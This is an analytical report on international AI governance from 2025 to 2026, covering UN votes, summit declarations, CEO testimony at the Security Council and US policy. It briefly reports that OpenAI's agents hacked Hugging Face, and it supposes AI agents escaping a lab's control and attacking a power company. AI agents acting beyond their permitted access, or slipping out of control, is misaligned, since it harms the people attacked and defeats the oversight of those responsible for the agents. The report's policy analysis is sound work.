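Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, doubted that other countries had the leverage to get such things. He told Perrigo that companies develop frontier AI almost entirely in the United States and, to a lesser extent, China, so "there isn't any forcing function" for a global conversation. The UN Panel's figures on who owns the largest AI supercomputers support his point.

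The middle powers do have some leverage. American AI companies want to sell in Europe, Canada and Australia, and would probably accept a testing requirement rather than give up those markets. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japan supplies many of the materials. Using these as a threat would harm the countries that did it and invite American retaliation, which may be why none of the governments has proposed it. The middle powers also have less leverage over what companies develop than over what they sell.

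The coalition has other divisions. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the General Assembly that a few technology companies were promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN and its scientific panel. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, was more concerned that AI's benefits would be shared unevenly, and offered to host a global AI hub with development banks and companies. Countries that mainly want access to AI can sign the same general statement as countries that mainly want control over it, but they may want to spend money and diplomatic effort on different things.

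Finland's communications minister, Lulu Ranne, said that the UN's special summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November had heeded the call (Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*). Finland was one of the two countries that wrote the call, so others may judge its influence differently.

### What the company leaders said in New Delhi

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in New Delhi that the world "urgently" needed safeguards on AI and that centralising the technology could lead to ruin. Perrigo reported that Altman also warned of a global totalitarian regime. Altman thought early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. He called for AI development to be spread widely and suggested an international body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency, an idea OpenAI first proposed in 2023.

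Altman and Kratsios both warned against centralisation, a day apart, but drew very different conclusions. Kratsios worried about officials controlling AI, while Altman worried about too few people having it and thought an international agency could help countries respond to new dangers. Altman's proposals for wider access and an international agency can conflict, because an agency that could inspect AI projects would itself hold a lot of power, and its job would be harder if many more people were developing advanced AI.

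Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke mainly about economic growth. He said advanced AI might let India's economy grow by 25 per cent a year, compared with 10 per cent for rich countries, and conceded that the numbers might "sound absurd". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most mental work, could arrive within five years. In 2025, he had given a range of five to ten years.

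These executives also came to do business. OpenAI agreed to use data centres belonging to Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian technology company, and to provide it with a business version of ChatGPT. OpenAI and Anthropic opened offices in Mumbai and Bengaluru, and Google promised to route more undersea cables between India and the United States. A forecast of 25 per cent growth is useful to a company that wants Indian customers, and spreading AI widely also means selling more of it. None of the three was a neutral outside expert, though their forecasts and warnings could still be right. The companies' formal commitments at the summit did not address the dangers that Altman described.

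### Altman and Amodei at the Security Council

By September the same companies were asking governments for much more. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Google had also disclosed safety incidents. In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei asked developers to improve their models more slowly. He also wanted independent evaluators to have complete access to the leading laboratories. Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips for training models, called the fears overblown.

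Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council on 23 September, the day after Trump rejected global control of AI at the General Assembly. Altman said that "labs in San Francisco alone" must not make the most important decisions, and that governments accountable to their people should shape them (BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026)). Amodei said that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole.

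Their specific requests, described in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), were more moderate than their warnings. Altman asked for common standards for measuring frontier models' capabilities and risks, fast and accurate incident reporting, and secure channels for governments and experts to share information about new threats. Governments could do all of this voluntarily, and he apparently did not repeat his suggestion of an agency like the IAEA.

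Amodei wanted countries to start with narrow agreements they could all support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed evaluation and verification systems so that countries could assess frontier models themselves. The ban alone would add little, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already bans countries from developing these weapons by any means. But the convention has no inspections, so his verification proposal could be more valuable.

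Sceptics can point out that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in the week or so since their calls to slow down, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Amodei also told the Council that Anthropic believed it had the best safety record in the industry, which promoted the company as well as supporting his argument. Common standards would suit large developers, who can afford to meet them and would rather follow one set of rules than many. Warnings about the power of AI may also impress investors.

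However, a real slowdown would cost both companies revenue, and Trump had already publicly threatened Amodei for asking for one. A company that cared only about profit would have had good reason to stay quiet in September. The simplest explanation is that Altman and Amodei believe much of what they say about the danger, but neither wants to slow down alone while competitors continue. Altman denied that competition kept OpenAI from slowing down alone, saying it had done so before and would do so again.

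### OpenAI's proposal for limits

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. Such limits could provide the shared risk threshold that the Paris declaration lacks. But the agreement can collapse as soon as one company expects to gain by leaving. The companies would also need a way to measure ability, and OpenAI has an interest in which measure they choose, since any limit will restrict some developers sooner than others.

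### Binding, voluntary or national

The table sorts the main participants by the strongest international arrangement each has publicly supported. Supporters of binding rules generally accept voluntary ones too.

| Firmest arrangement supported | Governments | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules, at least on some matters | The EU; France | Anthropic, for narrow bans with verification; OpenAI, if it still wants a body like the IAEA |
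| Voluntary coordination | India; the United Kingdom; probably China | Microsoft and Mistral, which signed in Paris |
| National rules only | Russia; the United States, apart from some voluntary texts | |

Russia's deputy ambassador told the Security Council in September that humans must keep control of AI, but that each state should decide on its own controls. He wanted any dialogue to be between governments and based on consensus. His position is close to what Kratsios said in New Delhi, although Russia and the United States presumably want national control for different reasons.

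The countries behind the Finnish and Norwegian call fall between the top two rows. They support mandatory testing, which implies law in some jurisdiction, but have agreed only to explore an institution that might enforce rules across borders. China is the hardest to place. It asks for a central UN role, which could mean binding rules, but it has endorsed only voluntary texts and has not said what limits it would accept on its own developers.

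## Which international work on AI has the United States joined, and which has it refused?

Kratsios's speech and the American signature on the New Delhi Declaration are consistent if the United States accepts AI work that is voluntary, technical or confined to a small group, and refuses work that the UN leads or that creates legal duties. American conduct from 2025 to late 2026 fits this rule more often than not. Several of the exceptions are awkward for Washington because it turned down voluntary work outside the UN, the kind its own delegates had said they preferred.

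### The vote on the UN Panel

The United States did not block the creation of the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue. The General Assembly adopted the founding resolution by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The United States chose not to oppose that resolution, though it was willing to oppose another one alone that morning. The American delegate called for a recorded vote on a resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics and cast the only vote against it.

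Less than six months later, the United States did object. On 12 February 2026, eight days before Kratsios spoke in New Delhi, the Assembly had only to appoint the 40 experts Guterres had recommended. The United States asked for a recorded vote and lost by 117 to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Only Paraguay joined it in voting no. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote.

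The American representative expressed a "strong objection" to the Panel "as currently constituted" and called it and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" new technology. The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) identified her as Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, and quoted two further reasons: the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and it disliked "the non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the Panel's members. She added that the administration would support "like-minded nations working together" on AI.

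The complaint about regulation is wrong, since the Panel only reviews research, but the one about the selection is more reasonable. Guterres said that two UN agencies and a UN office had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, but outsiders can't tell from an internal review why one candidate was chosen over another. Other governments raised such concerns without opposing the Panel. Ukraine said that one member, a Russian expert, had close links to a state-owned bank, and it abstained while supporting the Panel as a whole. The British representative asked the new members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and settling disagreements. America's European and Asian allies voted in favour.

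The United States objected in February and not in August, probably because its position had hardened in between. The phrase "as currently constituted" suggests another possible explanation, since the Panel had no members in August. But Lovelace's main point, that the UN had no business in this field, applied just as well then.

### Attending the Dialogue while attacking it

The United States called the Global Dialogue an overreach in February but still sent working-level officials to its first session in Geneva in July. Many other countries sent ministers, so the choice of officials was probably deliberate. It let the United States follow the discussion, and object to wording if necessary, without lending the meeting much prestige.

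Trump told the General Assembly on September 22 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Kratsios addressed the Security Council a day later and warned only that dialogue must not "drift" into global governance. Trump's phrase could cover almost anything, whereas Kratsios's warning leaves room for talks that do not lead to global governance. The American delegation in Geneva had acted more in line with Kratsios's position.

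### The Russian resolution of November 2026

Only Paraguay voted with the United States in February, but in late November 56 countries joined it in voting against a Russian draft resolution on AI governance. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions and includes every member state, approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. These figures come from EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), a summary of the UN's press release.

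Accounts differ on the date of the vote and the number of abstentions. The press release is dated 25 November, but the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported the result when it was still the evening of the 24th in New York, so the committee probably voted on the 24th. Kommersant also reported 42 abstentions instead of 47. The higher figure is more likely to be right because it brings the total to 183 votes, and the committee recorded totals of 183 and 184 on two other drafts in the same batch.

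Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft. In its 13 paragraphs, members would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss AI in development, leaving military uses aside. They would also support the Panel and the Dialogue and demand that human rights be respected "throughout the life cycle" of AI systems.

A European government could agree with nearly all of this, and the EU had warmly welcomed the Panel in February, but the EU still opposed the draft. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said that the text departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. That process is probably the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, in which governments may decide the future of the Panel and the Dialogue. The EU therefore objected to the procedure and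 the timing, and its opposition does not show that it has adopted the American view.

Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Britain said the vote itself showed that the text lacked consensus. Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay also voted no. Russia's sponsorship presumably mattered too, since few Western governments would want Russia to lead the UN's work on AI while it is at war with Ukraine, though none of them gave this as a reason.

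The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. This objection was much narrower than its delegate's language in February about sovereignty and overreach. It also resembles the administration's argument at home for regulating particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

Russia denied that the draft duplicated existing work. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said the countries in favour wanted to build their digital future without orders from a few states and corporations, and accused the West of using tricks to delay important decisions. Mexico voted yes but asked members to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue.

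The result is a poor measure of how many governments want the UN to govern AI, because so many were voting on procedure. The February vote is better evidence because it concerned only the Panel. The full General Assembly is due to take up the Russian draft in December.

### Military AI, inside and outside the UN

The United States made its fullest argument against UN work on AI in a debate about military uses of the technology. On 6 November 2025, the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* reports that the full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States voted no, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. A year earlier, under the Biden administration, it had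 voted for a similar text (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

The resolution's main practical result was three days of informal talks among governments in Geneva in 2026, followed by a summary. In its *Explanation of vote*, the United States delegation said this "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" to a global regime with "centralized control" over both AI and American soldiers. The talks themselves were far from such control, but the delegation was objecting to where they might lead. Kratsios made the same argument ten months later.

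The delegation then said it welcomed "engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN". It had an opportunity within three months, when Spain hosted a summit outside the UN on the responsible use of AI by armed forces, held in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. The summit was the third in a series that began in The Hague in 2023. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported for Reuters that 35 of the 85 countries present signed a voluntary declaration of 20 principles. The signatories affirmed that humans are responsible for AI-powered weapons, and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessment, thorough testing and training. They also agreed to share information about how each country oversees its systems, but only "where consistent with national security".

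The United States did not sign the A Coruña declaration, although it had endorsed the texts from the two earlier summits. More countries joined later, but the United States is not among the 45 listed in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). According to a commentary from RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, this was the first outcome document in the series that neither the United States nor China supported.

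Washington's reasons are less clear here than at the UN. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some countries were uncomfortable endorsing policies more concrete than those in the earlier texts. Delegates said that tension between the United States and Europe had made some governments hesitant to sign joint agreements. Either reason could apply to the United States, but neither involves the UN or binding rules, so the refusal is hard to reconcile with the statement from the previous November.

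Also on 1 December 2025, the Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt a text demanding that humans keep control of the systems that command nuclear weapons, including systems with AI in them. The United States again voted against, as did France and Britain. All three had already promised, in a joint paper in 2022, to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They evidently had no objection to the principle, and presumably did not want the Assembly making demands about their command systems. The vote is therefore weak evidence about the Trump administration's AI policy in particular.

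In the same explanation in which it rejected the military AI text, the delegation announced that it had joined the consensus on a UN process about the security of information technology, including cyberspace. Its conditions were that the process not add large costs and that the UN only facilitate voluntary help for countries that lack skills. It also objected to the mentions of gender and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals in the process's final report. Cybersecurity and AI increasingly overlap, so the decision to join shows that the American objection to the UN's role in technology is less general than it sounds.

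### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed them at the UN in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The convention is a framework to which members add protocols on particular weapons, and each protocol binds only the countries that accept it.

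The United States voted for General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, under the Biden administration. It then became one of six countries to oppose the resolution of 1 December 2025, which encouraged work towards new rules and passed with 164 votes. On 29 October 2026 the First Committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to "advance to negotiations". Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. He writes that Washington and Moscow preferred open-ended discussions to negotiations, and voluntary guidelines to a protocol.

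The convention's members met in Geneva on 16 November to decide what to do next. That day Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reported for Newsweek that the United States was expected to oppose talks on a binding treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots told him that only about a dozen countries shared that position and that 130 favoured a binding instrument. But the convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal that most support.

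On 21 November, a day later than planned, the members agreed to have a group of government experts draft an "international instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They put off deciding whether it would be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from the United States and Russia. The Red Cross said it regretted the result, but the Swiss president of the conference called it a "significant step forward".

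In October, the Peruvian diplomat responsible for the subject had proposed two years of negotiations leading to a "draft protocol", which would have been binding. The final decision keeps the two years but drops the protocol. The Science Diplomat reported in November 2026, in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, that the United States had wanted a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. Washington therefore seems to have succeeded in keeping the legal form open, but accepted a much faster schedule and a group that will write rules instead of just discussing them.

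The United States gave up little by joining the consensus, because it can block a binding protocol in 2028 and, if one somehow passed, could decline to accept it. But it could also have blocked the two-year mandate, and instead it let a UN conference begin writing rules on a military use of AI. A delegate who took Trump's September speech literally would have refused to allow that.

### The safety report and the testing network

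TIME reported in February 2026 that the United States had declined to back the second edition of the International AI Safety Report. Independent experts write the report, it commits no government to anything, and the UN doesn't run it. Because it only reviews published research, Kratsios's objections to bureaucracies and central control don't apply to it.

The best available explanation for why the administration did not back the report is that it covers the risks of general-purpose AI, which the administration thinks other governments exaggerate. Backing it would have lent some authority to the kind of concern that Kratsios dismissed two weeks later as "speculative". But the administration may simply not have wanted another commitment to an international project that its predecessor had supported.

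American officials work on some of the same risks elsewhere. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body formerly called the US AI Safety Institute, helps convene an international network of government institutes that test AI models. The network grew out of the 2024 Seoul summit, and the United States hosted its first meeting in San Francisco that November.

The institutes mainly try to make their tests comparable. Suppose the British and Japanese institutes both test whether a model will help someone break into a computer network, and one finds that it helps in 5 per cent of attempts and the other in 20 per cent. The difference could come from the language of the requests, the tools the model could use, or how the testers scored partial answers. Neither government can rely on the other's result until they know the cause. Solving such problems requires technical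 staff and shared access to methods, but not a declaration signed by ministers.

In December 2025 the members replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in the network's name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". The new name suits an American administration that talks about standards and avoids talking about safety. The change may have been needed to keep the United States involved, though Britain had already dropped "safety" from its own institute's name.

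The G7 and the OECD run another scheme of this kind. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since 2025, the OECD has invited companies to answer questions about how they follow the code, such as how they identify risks, test models before release and protect them from theft. It publishes the answers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that initially pledged to take part.

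The US government contributes little to this scheme, because companies do the reporting and nobody checks their answers or penalises those that don't respond. Still, it has stayed in a voluntary arrangement run by two of the bodies that its AI Action Plan criticised by name in July 2025. At the G7 summit in Canada in June 2025, the Trump administration also agreed to a joint statement on AI, mostly about helping businesses and governments adopt the technology.

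### Talks with China

Any agreement on the most capable models would need to include China, and the US and Chinese governments have discussed AI in 2026. The most concrete idea from these talks is a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Treasury Secretary Bessent described in September.

For example, if a Chinese laboratory lost control of AI agents that then attacked an American power company, Beijing could tell Washington that the attack was an accident. Without such a message, American officials might think the Chinese state had attacked deliberately, and retaliate. Neither country would have to limit what it develops, and no international body would be involved. The channel would help only if each side believed the other's messages, and a government that had ordered an attack would also want to call it an accident. But even an unreliable warning could give the other side a reason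 to wait before retaliating.

The channel should count as an American offer until both governments confirm it. Trump and President Xi Jinping did not sound close to a common policy when they spoke in Shenzhen, the Chinese city that hosted the Asia-Pacific summit in November. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety and for AI to remain under human control.

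The contrast may be smaller than it sounds. Almost every government that has spoken on the subject wants humans to stay in control, including the US government when it discusses its own weapons. Xi's formula does not commit China to any particular limit. An incident channel needs no agreement on regulation, so the two leaders could set one up even if they disagreed about everything they said in Shenzhen.

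### How well the rule fits

The table shows how well the main cases fit the rule that the United States accepts voluntary, technical or small-group work and refuses binding or UN-led work.

| Work | Who led it | What the United States did | Fits the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | France, with support for UN bodies | Did not sign | In part |
| Creation of the UN Panel and Global Dialogue, August 2025 | UN | Let it pass by consensus | No |
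| Talks on military AI, December 2025 | UN | Voted against | Yes |
| Human control of nuclear command, December 2025 | UN | Voted against | Yes |
| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Independent experts | Declined to back it | No |
| A Coruña declaration, February 2026 | Spain | Did not sign | No |
| Appointment of the UN Panel, February 2026 | UN | Voted against | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | India | Signed | Yes |
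| First Global Dialogue, July 2026 | UN | Attended at working level | In part |
| Incident channel with China, September 2026 | United States | Proposed it | Yes |
| Paris declaration on frontier AI, November 2026 | France | Did not sign | No |
| Rules on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | UN convention | Joined the consensus | In part |
| Russian resolution, November 2026 | Russia, at the UN | Voted against | Yes |
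| Network of testing institutes | Member governments | Takes part | Yes |
| Company reporting on AI | G7 and OECD | Takes part | Yes |

The rule fits eight of the 15 cases, fits three in part and fails in four. The cases hardly test the half of the rule about binding texts, because none of the texts was binding when Washington decided on it, and only the one on autonomous weapons might become binding. The Council of Europe has a binding treaty on AI, which the Biden administration signed in 2024 but the United States has not ratified. This fits the rule, but the United States leaves many treaties unratified for years under presidents of both parties.

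The administration also appears willing to use AI to strengthen a binding agreement. Trump told the General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system, and said he hoped the UN would play a constructive part. A month later, the US delegation predicted in its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) that AI would "increase confidence in arms control agreements". These plans would use AI to check compliance with rules on weapons, so they do not contradict Kratsios. They do show that the administration's dislike of international rules on AI does not extend to all international rules.

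The votes at the UN are also weaker evidence than they look, because the United States votes against so much there that some of its votes on AI may have had more to do with the UN than with AI. On the day it opposed the military AI resolution, it and Israel cast the only votes against a text on preventing an arms race in space, which 177 countries supported. In the batch of drafts that included the Russian one, it opposed a text on sand and dust storms because the text mentioned meetings in Tehran, and only two other countries opposed that text. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026) reported American votes against several more drafts, none of them about AI. In its *Explanation of vote* (2025) on nuclear weapons texts, the United States said its votes reflected a wish to make the UN "more efficient and fit for purpose".

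That cannot explain the refusals outside the UN, which are the main problem for the rule. The safety report, the A Coruña declaration and the Paris declaration of November 2026 were all voluntary. The Paris text even left safety standards to national authorities, and only nine governments signed it. All three are mainly about the dangers of AI or how to limit them, whereas the New Delhi Declaration, which the United States signed, never mentions risk.

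Washington does take part in some joint work on AI risks. The testing institutes measure dangerous capabilities, the OECD asks companies how they manage risks, and an incident channel with China would be there in case something went wrong. In these cases, officials or companies do the work, and the government does not have to endorse a public statement that AI is dangerous. The administration seems more willing to work on the risks quietly than to sign a document about them. Its silence when the Assembly created the Panel and its presence at the Dialogue also fit this pattern.

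Another possibility is that the United States had no single policy. Kratsios's White House office made the speeches, the Commerce Department works with the testing network, the Treasury proposed the channel with China, and State Department diplomats cast the votes. Departments often differ about international cooperation, and an incident channel looks more useful to an official who deals with financial stability than to one whose job is to promote American technology. Bessent also took part in the Paris discussion in November.

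The distinction between quiet work and public statements explains more of the decisions in the table than the original rule does. But it is easy to find a pattern in past decisions, and one that fits 15 of them may be much worse at predicting the next.
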